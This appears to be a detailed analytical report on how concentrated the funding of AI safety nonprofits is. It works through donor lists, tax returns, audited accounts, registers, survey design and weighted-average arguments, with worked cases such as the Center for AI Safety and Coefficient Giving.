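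FAR.AI also runs a small grant programme for academics and independent researchers. In *Grantmaking*, it attributes the programme's funding to a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). If this grant was also part of the 2025 commitments, Coefficient's three grants total $21.1 million, or 70 percent of $30 million.

The range of 22 to 70 percent is wide because of the dates, and the actual share could be higher still, since Coefficient may have made other grants to FAR.AI in 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation of grants, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 support as $200,000 plus $719,000 in matching pledges, which FAR.AI would receive only if other people gave too. Together, these come to $919,000, about 3 percent of $30 million. An announcement that lists both funders as "principal supporters" doesn't show how much their support differs.

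FAR.AI passes the $12 million on to other researchers and cannot use it to pay its own staff. If Alder gave Northgate another $2 million to grant to others, Northgate's revenue would double to $4 million and Alder's share would rise from 60 to 80 percent, but Northgate's own operations would depend on Alder no more than before. An analyst interested in whether an organization would survive losing a funder should therefore exclude money for regranting from both the funder's contribution and the organization's total revenue. The researchers who receive FAR.AI's grants will record FAR.AI as their funder, so an analyst tracing ultimate donors would have to count that money as Coefficient's.

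Organizations have reasons to publish their funders' names and leave out the amounts. Coefficient Giving argues that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence. It thinks a conservative group does better when its donors are known to be conservative, and that a group trying to shape policy in Europe does better with donors who are known to be European. Such a group gains from naming a conservative or European foundation, however small the grant, but may gain nothing from adding that the grant made up, for example, 4 percent of its budget. Lists of funders without amounts are therefore likely to make funding look more evenly spread than it is.

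METR publishes a longer list of names. As of 24 November 2026, METR thanked:

- the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organization;
- individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm;
- seven foundations, among them the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Astralis Foundation;
- the UK government's AI Security Institute;
- the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and of Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform;
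- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for its recommendations;
- four named individuals and "many others".

Coefficient Giving is not on the list, which suggests that METR relies on it less than most comparable organizations do, although "many others" could include it. The list is consistent with the top funder having a low share, but also with one donor giving 70 percent and many small donors giving the rest.

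The Audacious Project is the most likely candidate for METR's dominant donor, at least for the earlier years, and METR calls it the source of its first institutional-scale funding. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the award, which METR shared with RAND, and described the project as a collaborative funding initiative. As with Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, tracing the money to the individual donors may make METR look much less dependent on a single source, but METR does not name those donors.

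METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes significant free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. If that use were given a dollar value and counted as revenue, the companies would appear as in-kind donors. METR also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which it describes as a small part of its income. Its tax return for 2024 showed no fees for services, so the contract income probably began later.

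METR has tightened its policy on donations from AI company employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote as METR's head that it was open to such donations, as long as they excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Her post is undated, but a reply places METR's Audacious award in the previous year, which dates the post to 2025. By November 2026, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Testing the first policy would have required the combined total of employees' gifts, which organizations don't have to report on any tax form. Outsiders can't check the second policy either without donors' names.

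*Why donate?* also shows how a donation platform can make many small donors look like one large donor. METR recommends giving through Every.org, which collects donations and passes them on in batches as unrestricted grants. If 500 people gave METR $1,000 each this way, its books could show $500,000 from Every.org. Losing Every.org would still cause METR some trouble, but most of those people could presumably give another way.

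### Fundraising posts and other people's summaries

Organizations that ask the public for money usually say how much they spend. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and an expanded budget of $5.1 million. The nonprofit, which researches the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, already had enough money to run on the baseline budget until mid-December 2026. It wanted another $3.9 million to expand and continue until June 2027.

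Forethought did not say who supplied the money it already held. An analyst could find grants to Forethought in funders' databases and divide each funder's total by the $4.1 million, which gives a usable estimate of how much of the planned spending that funder covers. But spending differs from revenue, and an organization that has just raised two years of funding will have much more revenue than expenses. The estimate also assumes that Forethought kept to its budget.

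The post does name two endorsers, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, which had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors in their networks. A donor who responded might have relied on Coefficient's judgement without having any connection to Moskovitz's money. If Coefficient changed its mind about Forethought, support from these donors and from Moskovitz's money could weaken together. The accounts would list a gift from such a donor only under the donor's name or that of Giving What We Can or Every.org, the platforms through which Forethought takes donations.

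Fundraising posts would also be an unrepresentative sample of the field. They probably underrepresent the organizations most dependent on a single funder, because an organization whose whole budget comes from one satisfied foundation has little reason to appeal to the public. Organizations that have just lost their main funder have a strong reason to post, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction.

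Commentators sometimes calculate figures that the organizations do not publish. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the AI industry newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. It also names Tallinn as the primary funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. The essay gives no amounts to support either claim, and "operating revenue" may exclude some income.

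It also gives $336 million as both Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 and its grants to all causes since 2011. These can't both be right, since Coefficient also spends heavily on global health and other causes. The claims about individual organizations might still be correct, but an analyst should rebuild them from grant records and accounts before using them.

### Concentration notes in audited accounts

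Audited accounts are the only common US document in which someone independent checks a statement about large donors. The relevant rule is Topic 275, on risks and uncertainties, in the accounting standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets them for American companies and nonprofits. It covers concentrations in the volume of business with a particular customer, supplier, lender, grantor or contributor. An organization must disclose a concentration if three conditions hold:

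- it exists at the date of the accounts;
- it exposes the organization to a severe impact in the near term, which means within a year of that date;
- it is at least reasonably possible that the events that could cause the impact will happen in that time.

The standard treats the loss of any customer, grantor or contributor as always at least reasonably possible, so the third condition is automatically met. A charity with a dominant funder therefore can't omit the note on the grounds that the relationship is excellent. It can only argue that losing the money would not have a severe effect, or that the amount is immaterial.

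The rule sets no percentage threshold and does not require the donor's name. Many accountants start from about 10 percent of revenue or contributions. Northgate might report in its note that one donor provided 80 percent of contributions in 2025. Alder's $1.2 million is 80 percent of the $1.5 million Northgate received in grants and gifts, but only 60 percent of its total revenue. An analyst has to check which denominator the note uses, and can usually convert between the two using the statement of activities, the nonprofit equivalent of an income statement.

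Notes often give a combined share for several donors. If two donors together provided 90 percent of contributions, the larger gave between 45 and 90 percent. If the charity lists only donors above 10 percent, the upper limit falls to 80 percent. When k donors, each above a cut-off c, together provide a share s, the largest provided at least s ÷ k and at most s − (k − 1) × c. This range is often too wide to show whether the largest donor's share exceeds a threshold of 50 percent.

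Outside AI safety, the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, attributed more than 80 percent of its revenue from customer contracts to one unnamed customer in its audited accounts for both 2021 and 2022. Most readers could identify the customer as Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. An AI safety organization's largest donor would often be as easy to identify, because Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish their grants.

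Some accounts also give a percentage for receivables, which are grants that donors have promised but not yet paid. If 95 percent of receivables come from one donor, the organization's income in the next year or two is likely to be concentrated even if last year's was not.

Analysts can use the notes only if they can get the accounts. California, where many AI safety organizations are based, requires charities with gross revenue of $2 million or more, excluding certain government money, to have their accounts audited and make them public within nine months of the year's end. Smaller charities often have an audit only if a funder requires one, and they may keep it private. The smallest organizations, which are probably the most likely to have a single funder, are therefore the least likely to publish a note.

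An auditor checks the percentage against the charity's records of who paid, so they would have no obvious reason to object if the note counted two donors for two grants that Coefficient recommended.

### Accounts and registers outside the United States

Charities in England and Wales with income above £25,000 must file their accounts with their regulator, the Charity Commission, within ten months of the end of their financial year. The Commission publishes the accounts online. For years ending in 2025, charities with income above £1 million needed a full audit, and most with income between £25,000 and £1 million could have a lighter review by an independent examiner instead.

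Larger charities follow the Charities SORP (Statement of Recommended Practice), an accounting code that divides income into donations, charitable activities, trading and investments. It does not generally require a charity to name its donors, but the note on funds can identify some of them. When a donor gives money for a particular purpose, the charity must keep it as a restricted fund and explain the purpose and movements of each material fund. Many charities label these funds with the donors' names. If Northgate were British and Alder had paid for one project, Northgate's accounts might show an "Alder Foundation: model evaluations" fund with £900,000 of income for the year.

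Accounts combine unrestricted grants into a general total, so this method works best where funders pay for projects. General support is common in AI safety, and includes Coefficient's largest grants to Epoch. A British charity with similar support might detail its small project grants in the notes to its accounts but omit the donor that covers its salaries. Trustees' reports often thank the main funders by name, so an analyst can at least search those funders' grants databases.

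British nonprofits that are not charities can disclose much less than charities do. A small company may file a balance sheet without an income statement, which leaves out even the total income needed to calculate each funder's share.

The EU Transparency Register requires disclosures that are more useful for measuring funding concentration than those in any of these sources. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run it jointly for organizations that try to influence EU policy. A registrant that does not represent commercial interests must state its total budget for the latest financial year and its main types of funding. It must also name every contributor that gave more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of the budget, and state the amount.

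For an organization with a dominant funder, an analyst could calculate the top-funder share from the entry. If Northgate registered its €2 million budget and a €1.2 million contribution from Alder, its share would be 60 percent. An organization that correctly listed no contributors would have either a top-funder share of 10 percent or less or a budget under €100,000.

The main limitation is coverage, since a research group with no business in Brussels has no reason to register. An organization that does register may enter only the budget of its Brussels office. Its largest contributor may then be its own headquarters, whose funders would have to be traced in another country. Registrants are asked for the contributor's name, so they could also correctly enter an intermediary and leave out the people behind it. The register's secretariat checks entries and can investigate complaints, but the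 figures are self-declared and unaudited.

### Surveys

A survey could in principle cover every organization that these documents miss, including small projects under another charity's legal umbrella and groups in countries without a public register. No published survey appears to have produced a usable top-funder share for AI safety organizations or for the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and from which much of AI safety philanthropy grew. Surveys of these groups' leaders have mostly asked about hiring and how short of money they feel, which does not measure how concentrated their funding is.

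A sound questionnaire would have to ask for numbers that a finance manager can copy from the accounts. "How diversified is your funding?" invites an opinion, and "Is your main source of income foundations, individuals, companies or government?" measures the kind of payer and not the number. Better questions would be along these lines:

1. When did your last completed financial year end, and what was your total revenue for that year, excluding support in kind?
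2. How much of it was money to grant on to others?
3. Leaving out that money, how much came from your largest funder? Count together all grants recommended by the same adviser, whichever entity paid them.
4. How much came from the largest ultimate donor you know of, counting gifts through donor-advised funds and pooled funds?
5. What were the answers to questions 1 to 3 for each of the two years before that?
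6. May the researchers publish your funder's name, your exact share, both or neither?

Questions 3 and 4 separate the two kinds of dependence that a single question would mix up. An organization that will not give exact figures could choose a range, but the ranges need to break at the thresholds the researchers plan to report, such as 50 and 80 percent. A range of 40 to 60 percent would not show whether an organization is above 50 percent. Projects hosted by another charity should answer separately from their host.

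The list of organizations to contact matters as much as the wording. All 114 organizations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round have attracted at least one major AI safety funder, so using that convenient list would leave out organizations that have none. A list of Coefficient's grantees would be worse, since it would leave out every organization that Coefficient doesn't fund. Researchers could reduce the problem by combining several funders' lists with organization directories and job boards, and by recording why they included each organization.

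Non-response is harder to fix. If 24 of 60 organizations answer a survey and 12 of those get more than half their revenue from one funder, the survey's headline figure would be 50 percent. The other 36 could all be diversified or all be dependent on one funder, so the true share could be from 20 percent (12 of 60) to 80 percent (48 of 60). A larger sample with the same response rate would leave that range just as wide.

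A survey would probably understate how many organizations depend on one funder. An organization with a dominant funder may find that embarrassing to report or worry about its standing with other donors, while one that has worked to diversify has a reason to publicize it. The smallest projects also have nobody whose job is to answer questionnaires about revenue. Suppose 60 of 100 organizations are dependent and 30 percent of them answer, compared with 50 percent of the other 40. The survey would get answers from 18 dependent and 20 diversified organizations, so it would put the dependent share at 47 percent instead of 60.

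The bias could run the other way if the survey's stated purpose were to persuade donors that the field needs more funders, because dependent organizations would then have the most to gain by answering. The sponsor also matters, since few grantees would want to tell their largest funder how much they depend on it, and some would be reluctant to tell anyone who might pass the information on.

An analyst who knows how much less likely dependent organizations are to reply can correct the result. Let o be the share of respondents that are dependent, and let q be the response rate of dependent organizations divided by that of the others. The true share is then o ÷ (o + q × (1 − o)). In the example, o is 47 percent and q is 0.6, so the true share is 60 percent.

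q is hard to estimate, but public records can help. Researchers could use funders' databases, donor lists like Epoch's and published budgets to classify some organizations before sending out the questionnaire, then compare response rates between the groups. The organizations they could classify would mostly be larger and more open, so the estimate might not hold for the small projects that a survey is most needed to reach.

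## How many organizations depend on one funder

A tax return, donor list or survey answer gives one organization's top-funder share, often only as a range. To estimate how common dependence on one funder is across AI safety, an analyst has to combine dozens of these figures. The result depends on which organizations the analyst includes, which years the figures cover, how large a share counts as dependence, and how the analyst treats organizations with unknown budgets.

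### From single budgets to a field-wide share

The analyst should fix the list of organizations before looking at anyone's funding. Otherwise, organizations that publish their donors will be overrepresented. Trace, Manifund's grants database, is a possible starting point. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covered more than 1,800 recipients at its launch, going back to 2003. It would need pruning, because it also includes many animal welfare grants that came along with other funders' data, and Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and may have got some wrong. But pruning the list to surviving organizations would omit those that closed because their funder left, which are the clearest cases of dependence.

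An analyst needs a rule for when to merge affiliated organizations. The Center for AI Safety has a sister organization for advocacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose 2023 revenue Cause IQ puts at $718,870. The Center's own revenue that year was about $16.1 million. If the analyst merges them, a donor who supplied all of the Action Fund's revenue would account for only about 4 percent of the combined income. If the analyst keeps them separate, the Action Fund would be completely dependent on that donor. Merging seems right when neither organization would survive if the other failed, provided the analyst removes any transfers between them.

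Projects inside other charities are easy to miss in a search of recipients' names. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists $1,960,000 for Epoch's work under another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities. It lists $500,000 for Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, under the Center for Applied Rationality.

The period should be the same for every organization, or as close as their financial years allow. A count that combines one organization's share for 2022 with another's for 2025 isn't accurate for either year.

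Considering what would happen if the largest funder left helps in choosing a threshold for dependence. If that funder supplies a share s of revenue, revenue from the other sources would have to grow to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its current size to maintain the budget.

| Top-funder share | How much the other income must grow if that funder leaves |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
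| 90% | 10 times |

An organization that gets 50 percent of its budget from one funder would have to double its other funding to replace that money, which is hard but sometimes possible. At 80 percent, it would have to multiply its other funding by five, which is rarely realistic within a year or two. These are therefore reasonable thresholds, although no rule sets them. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to keep any one source to a minority of their funding, so some probably stay just below 50 percent on purpose. An analyst who reports only the 50 percent count would treat an organization at 49 percent the same as one at 5 percent. Reporting the counts at both thresholds, along with the median share, avoids most of this problem.

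For the remaining organizations, whose budgets are unknown, partial records still limit the largest funder's possible share. Suppose an organization has revenue of $2 million, and funders' databases show $700,000 from one foundation and $300,000 from another. The largest funder gave at least 35 percent, and gave 85 percent if the untraced $1 million also came from that foundation. If the tax return shows that $400,000 of the untraced money was fees and interest, the maximum falls to 65 percent. The organization counts as dependent if the minimum share is at or above the threshold, as not dependent if the maximum is below it, and as unresolved otherwise.

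In symbols, let n be the number of organizations on the list, d the number that are certainly dependent and u the number that are unresolved. Then:

- the lowest possible field-wide share = d ÷ n;
- the highest possible field-wide share = (d + u) ÷ n.

Suppose the list has 40 organizations. The analyst can calculate exact shares for 22 of them, and 9 of those get at least half of their revenue from one funder. Depending on the other 18, the number that depend on one funder this much is between 9 and 27, or 23 to 68 percent of the list. If partial records show that two of those 18 are above the threshold and four are below it, the range narrows to between 11 and 23, or 28 to 58 percent.

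The analyst could instead ignore the 18 organizations without exact shares and report 9 of 22, or 41 percent. That looks more precise, but it assumes that organizations with poor records resemble those with good ones. The analyst could also guess and label the guess, as Trace does for funders that don't publish their giving. If each of the 12 unresolved organizations has an even chance of being dependent, the estimate is 17 of 40, or 43 percent. The bounds should appear next to this estimate, because the even chance reflects only a lack of information.

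### Did the Center for AI Safety get nearly half its revenue from one funder?

The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says the Center got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) between 2022 and 2023. Readers can check this claim against public records.

Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* gives the Center's revenue for 2022, its first year, as $6,660,060. Longterm Wiki (2026) gives the same figure and adds $16,089,191 for 2023 and $10,235,085 for 2024. The total for 2022 and 2023 is $22,749,251. The wiki attributes its figures to ProPublica's database, and an AI model checked them. The 2023 figure needs confirmation most, because it is the largest and has no second source here.

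Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to the Center in those two years. The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, and Open Philanthropy's notice of a final "exit grant".

| Grant | Awarded | Amount | Share of 2022–23 revenue |
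|---|---|---|---|
| General support | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | 22.7% |
| Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | 6.3% |
| General support | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | 17.7% |
| Exit grant, general support | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | 8.2% |
| Total | | $12,485,288 | 54.9% |

The share is 46.7 percent without the exit grant, which fits "nearly half", and a little over half with it. Longterm Wiki's list of the Center's funders gives about $10.6 million from Open Philanthropy for 2022 and 2023, which matches the other three grants. It separately lists about $1.9 million from Good Ventures for 2024, which is probably the exit grant under the name of the foundation that paid it. The essay may have used a list like this one. Anyone using such a list should note that the two names stand for the same money and advisers.

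Either treatment of the exit grant is defensible. Open Philanthropy awarded it in 2023 but meant it to cover about a year of operations, mostly in 2024. This one grant, worth 8 percent of the Center's revenue, therefore determines whether the Center counts as dependent at the 50 percent threshold. The Center was well below the 80 percent threshold either way.

Good Ventures' tax return confirms that it paid the two largest grants by June 2023. Those grants make up 40 percent of the two years' revenue, so Good Ventures supplied at least that share if the revenue figures are right. The return doesn't list the $1,433,000 grant. Good Ventures may have paid it later, or the money may have come from another entity. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile built from funders' tax filings, shows $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023. That foundation hosts donor-advised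 funds, and Coefficient uses such funds to make grants. The two amounts differ by only $22,200, which could be coincidence, but an analyst who added the community foundation's payment to Open Philanthropy's published grants might count the same money twice.

Separate shares for 2022 and 2023 are much less reliable than the two-year figure. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sent the Center money between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The Center recorded $6,658,500 in contributions for 2022. If that included Open Philanthropy's $5.16 million, only $1.5 million came from FTX and all other donors. If FTX sent more than that, the Center must have recorded at least some of Open Philanthropy's November grant in 2023.

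| | Open Philanthropy's share of 2022 revenue | Its share of 2023 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Center records the November 2022 grant in 2022 | 77% | 46% |
| Center records it in 2023 | 0% | 78% |

The second row seems more likely. The first implies that other donors gave the Center almost $9 million in 2023, but funders' filings show only a small part of that. The second implies that the Center depended on a different funder in 2022, possibly FTX. Both rows have the same two-year total.

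The essay's claim is about right for the years it covers, though "about half" would be safer than "nearly half". It is a poor guide to the Center's position after the exit grant. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile from a company that sells data on nonprofits, reports that no funder provided half or more of the Center's 2024 revenue, and that the largest grant was above $1.9 million, about 19 percent of revenue. But ChatGPT wrote the profile's summary, and the evidence behind it may be thin. The filings that Grantable collects account for $2.3 million of the Center's 2024 revenue, or 22 percent, so a company relying on such records could easily have missed a dominant funder.

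### Fourteen organizations

The table applies the same method to fourteen organizations and gives a minimum or maximum where an exact share can't be calculated. "Coefficient" includes grants made under its old name and paid by Good Ventures.

Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* lists Coefficient grants to Lightcone of $4.5 million in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023. If Lightcone's revenue over those two years was under $15 million, Coefficient provided more than half of it. These grants are weak evidence about Lightcone's current funding, because Coefficient later stopped funding it. The same entry lists a Coefficient grant to GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, along with other grants to GovAI. Impala's summary of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group with revenue of $673,200 in its 2024 filing, is also AI-written. The rows for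 Epoch AI, FAR.AI, BlueDot Impact and MIRI use figures calculated earlier from the organizations' own documents.

| Organization | Largest known funder | Share, and of what | Period | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient | 43–86% of revenue | 2025 | Its donor list | Good for gifts; contract income unknown |
| Center for AI Safety | Coefficient | 47–55% of revenue | 2022–23 | Funder's grant pages; Longterm Wiki | Good for grants; fair for revenue |
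| Center for AI Safety | Not named | 19% or more, reportedly under 50%, of revenue | 2024 | Impala | Weak |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient | At least 36% of money raised | Up to September 2026 | Chief executive's total; Coefficient's grant | Fair; no start date |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient | 22–70% of commitments, possibly more | 2025 | Its announcement; funder's records | Fair; grant dates uncertain |
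| MIRI | Not named | At most 39% of revenue | 2024 | Its tax return | Good |
| METR | Not named | At most 99.7% of revenue | 2024 | ProPublica | Good, but nearly uninformative |
| Center for AI Policy | Not named | Reportedly under 50% of revenue | 2024 filing | Impala | Weak |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Not named | Unknown | 2023 | Cause IQ | Good for revenue; no donors |
| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn | "Primary funder", no amount | Not stated | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Weak |
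| Lightcone Infrastructure | Coefficient | $7.5m in grants, share unknown | 2022–23 | Longterm Wiki | Fair for grants; no revenue |
| GovAI | Not established | Unknown | – | Longterm Wiki | Lists several grants; no revenue |
| Forethought | Not named | Unknown; budget of $4.1m | 2026 | Its fundraising post | Fair for budget; no donors |
| Apollo Research | Not established | Unknown | – | – | – |
| MATS | Not established | Unknown | – | – | – |

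At a threshold of 50 percent in each organization's latest period, none of the organizations is certainly dependent on one funder, and only MIRI is certainly not. The share of the fourteen that depends on one funder is therefore between 0 and 93 percent. Accepting both of Impala's summaries lowers the top to 79 percent, and counting Epoch as dependent, which is probably correct, raises the bottom to 7 percent. That range is still too wide for the table to show whether most AI safety organizations depend on one funder.

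Coefficient provided at least a third of Epoch's revenue in 2025, of the Center for AI Safety's revenue over 2022 and 2023, and of the money BlueDot has raised. The Center for AI Safety was far below the 80 percent threshold over its first two years combined.

The table also makes Coefficient look more dominant than the data can show. Coefficient is the largest known funder in every row with a dollar amount for a named funder, partly because of its size and partly because it publishes almost all its grants with amounts. An organization that gets 90 percent of its budget from a private donor would appear as "not named". The fourteen organizations are also all well known, so even complete figures for them would be weak evidence about small groups.

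A usable estimate would not require perfect accounts. Because there are fourteen organizations, resolving one narrows the range by about seven percentage points. Apollo, GovAI, MATS, Lightcone and Forethought could each resolve their own row by reporting their total revenue and the amount from their largest funder for the same year.

### Abramovitch's weighted average

Marcus Abramovitch proposed a way to estimate dependence on one funder without recipients' accounts. He was writing about effective altruism as a whole. Two years after FTX collapsed in November 2022, many people in the movement were calling for more diverse funding, and he argued that they were ignoring basic arithmetic. If one funder provides 89 percent of the movement's money, its average share of organizations' budgets, weighted by budget size, must also be about 89 percent.

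The identity behind this is sound. For organization i, let R(i) be revenue, r(i, A) the amount received from funder A, and p(i) = r(i, A) ÷ R(i) the share of revenue that comes from A. Let w(i) be the organization's weight, which is R(i) divided by the revenue of all the organizations together. Then:

sum of w(i) × p(i) = sum of r(i, A) ÷ sum of R(i).

R(i) cancels in each term on the left, leaving the money from A divided by the organizations' total revenue, which is A's share of the total. The left side is a dollar-weighted average, so each organization counts in proportion to its revenue. The equation holds for any set of organizations, as long as both sides cover the same organizations over the same period and include all of their income.

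Abramovitch's figures for 2023 were as follows.

| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 691 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 33 |
| Polaris Ventures (his estimate) | 15 |
| Other individual donors (his estimate) | 15 |
| EA Funds, a set of pooled funds | 14 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 8.3 |
| Nonlinear Network, a platform for applying to many donors at once | 1.5 |
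| Total | 777.8 |

Open Philanthropy's share is 691 ÷ 777.8, or 89 percent. He concluded that some organizations could diversify but most could not. He thought diversifying would be easiest for organizations with budgets under $500,000, because they barely affect the average, and "basically impossible" for those above $5 million. In his view, the movement should look for new donors over the long term, spend a little less, sell some services, and otherwise accept its reliance on Open Philanthropy.

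His argument is strongest when the pool of money is fixed. Suppose the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves $1 million from one organization to another, and Open Philanthropy fills the gap at the first and gives $1 million less to the second. The second organization becomes more diversified and the first less, but the weighted average stays the same. It can change only if other donors give more or Open Philanthropy gives less.

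If funder A provides a share S of all revenue, then at least (S − t) ÷ (1 − t) of the revenue belongs to organizations that get a share t or more from A. This minimum occurs when those organizations get everything from A and the others get just under t. With S at 89 percent and t at 50 percent, at least 78 percent of the revenue is in organizations that get half or more of their income from Open Philanthropy. Those could be a few large organizations among hundreds of diversified small ones, so an average of 89 percent doesn't mean that most organizations are near 89 percent, or even that most depend on Open Philanthropy.

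The claim about organizations above $5 million doesn't follow either. On Abramovitch's figures, other donors gave $87 million, enough to fully fund 17 organizations with budgets of $5 million each without Open Philanthropy, although almost nothing would be left for anyone else. A large organization may well struggle to raise that much from other donors, but the weighted average doesn't show that it can't.

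### Money from outside the movement

Commenters on Abramovitch's argument mainly objected to the denominator. His $778 million is what effective altruist donors gave, but the identity requires what the organizations received from all donors. One commenter pointed out that many donors to the movement's causes have no connection to it. For instance, the Navigation Fund supports the Shrimp Welfare Project, and Crustacean Compassion had operated for about five years before Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2021. The commenter also noted that Lightcone had raised over $1.1 million in a month after losing Open Philanthropy's support.

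Abramovitch had acknowledged the assumption and called it a decent simplification. He left out $318 million from GiveWell, partly because many of its donors wouldn't call themselves effective altruists. The commenter replied that this was also true of most people who donate through Giving What We Can, whom Abramovitch had tried to include. Using unofficial figures, the commenter estimated that Giving What We Can's platform alone had moved about $34 million in the previous year. Abramovitch had allowed $15 million for all individual donors.

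The table gives the effect of different denominators. The last column uses the formula above, with the threshold at 50 percent.

| Denominator | Total | Open Philanthropy's share | Revenue that must be in organizations getting half or more from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's list | $778m | 89% | At least 78% |
| With $34m from individuals instead of $15m | $797m | 87% | At least 73% |
| His list plus another funder the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $811m | 85% | At least 70% |
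| His list plus GiveWell | $1,096m | 63% | At least 26% |
| His list plus $604m from outside | $1,382m | 50% | No minimum |

Abramovitch gave the 85 percent figure in reply to a commenter whose employer relied on a wealthy donor outside the usual list. He was right that one or two more donors of that size would barely change it. Including GiveWell's money changes it a lot, although Open Philanthropy also gives to GiveWell, so some of the $318 million may be counted twice. Removing any overlap would raise the 63 percent figure. Measuring the outside money would require adding up the organizations' revenue, which Abramovitch agreed would have been the ideal analysis.

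The numerator has a similar problem, which the commenters didn't raise. The $691 million is everything Open Philanthropy gave, and much of that went to institutions that nobody would list as effective altruist organizations. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 includes $6.3 million for a malnutrition project at the International Rescue Committee, $4.5 million for Brigham and Women's Hospital and $9 million for a programme at the US Agency for International Development. For the identity to hold, the analyst has to either include the whole revenue of each of these bodies in the denominator or take the grants out of the numerator.

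Analysts of AI safety funding need to take the same care. That return lists four payments to RAND totaling $26.7 million, and $17.9 million for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An analyst who leaves RAND and Georgetown off the list of recipients, because most of their work is on other subjects, also has to leave out this $44.6 million. Otherwise, Coefficient's share of the remaining organizations' budgets would look larger than it is.

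Another commenter noted that people tend to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as the mark of an effective altruist organization and overlook groups that do similar work with other money or avoid the label. If organizations get onto the list because a funder supports them, that funder will appear to support nearly everyone on it.

### One large organization and nine small ones

Even when all the accounts are complete, the possible answers can be far apart. In an invented field, one organization has revenue of $50 million and gets 95 percent of it from funder A, while nine others have revenue of $1 million each and get 20 percent of it from A. A gives $47.5 million to the large organization and $1.8 million to the nine small ones. A therefore provides $49.3 million of the field's $59 million in revenue, although only one of the ten organizations gets most of its revenue from A.

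| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Organizations that get at least half of their revenue from A | 1 of 10 |
| Median share of revenue from A | 20% |
| Simple average share from A | 27.5% |
| Dollar-weighted average, which is also A's share of all revenue | 84% |
| Share of revenue that belongs to organizations dependent on A | 85% |

If A halved its giving, the field would lose 42 percent of its revenue, which is half the dollar-weighted average of 84 percent. The count gives the number of boards that would have to find a new main donor, which is one. For someone choosing among the ten organizations as a place to work, the median is more useful, and the share at the particular organization is better still. The last row shows how likely a typical job in the field is to depend on A, assuming that jobs are roughly proportional to revenue.

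A donor who wants to make the field less dependent on A needs more than one of these figures. Replacing A's money at all nine small organizations would cost $1.8 million a year and lower A's share of the field's revenue by three percentage points. Bringing A's share of the large organization's revenue below half would take more than $22.5 million a year, unless the organization became much smaller. If the donor cares most about having some groups that can criticize A without fear for their budgets, the field already has nine, though together they have only 15 percent of its revenue.

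The dollar-weighted average also depends heavily on which organizations are on the list. If the analyst classifies the large organization as a general think tank and drops it, A's share of revenue falls from 84 to 20 percent, and the count of dependent organizations goes from one in ten to none in nine. Anyone who publishes a figure for A's share should therefore name the largest organizations included in it.

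These measures only cover dependence on A, but an organization can also depend on another funder. Suppose each of the nine small organizations gets 70 percent of its revenue from another funder, B. B gives $6.3 million in total, about 11 percent of the field's money, so it would rank far behind A among donors. Yet each of the ten organizations depends on a single funder, and nine of them would have to replace most of their income if B left.

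## How multi-year grants distort a single year's figures

An analyst counting dependent organizations needs each one's top-funder share, but a single year's share can be badly wrong if a funder pays for several years at once. For example, Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to manage AI systems that might act against human interests, had revenue of $10,036,347 in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million left at year-end.

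### When a grant becomes revenue

Under cash accounting, an organization records income when the money arrives, but under accrual accounting it records income when it becomes entitled to the money, which may be years before the last payment.

For grants, the US accrual rule comes from a 2018 update by the Financial Accounting Standards Board. A decision chart in KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants* gives the steps:

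1. If each side directly receives something of about equal value, the payment is an exchange, such as Northgate's contract to test a company's model. Otherwise it is normally a contribution.
2. A contribution is conditional if the agreement includes both a barrier the recipient has to overcome and a right for the donor to take the money back or stop paying.
3. A conditional contribution becomes revenue when the recipient meets the conditions. An unconditional one becomes revenue immediately.

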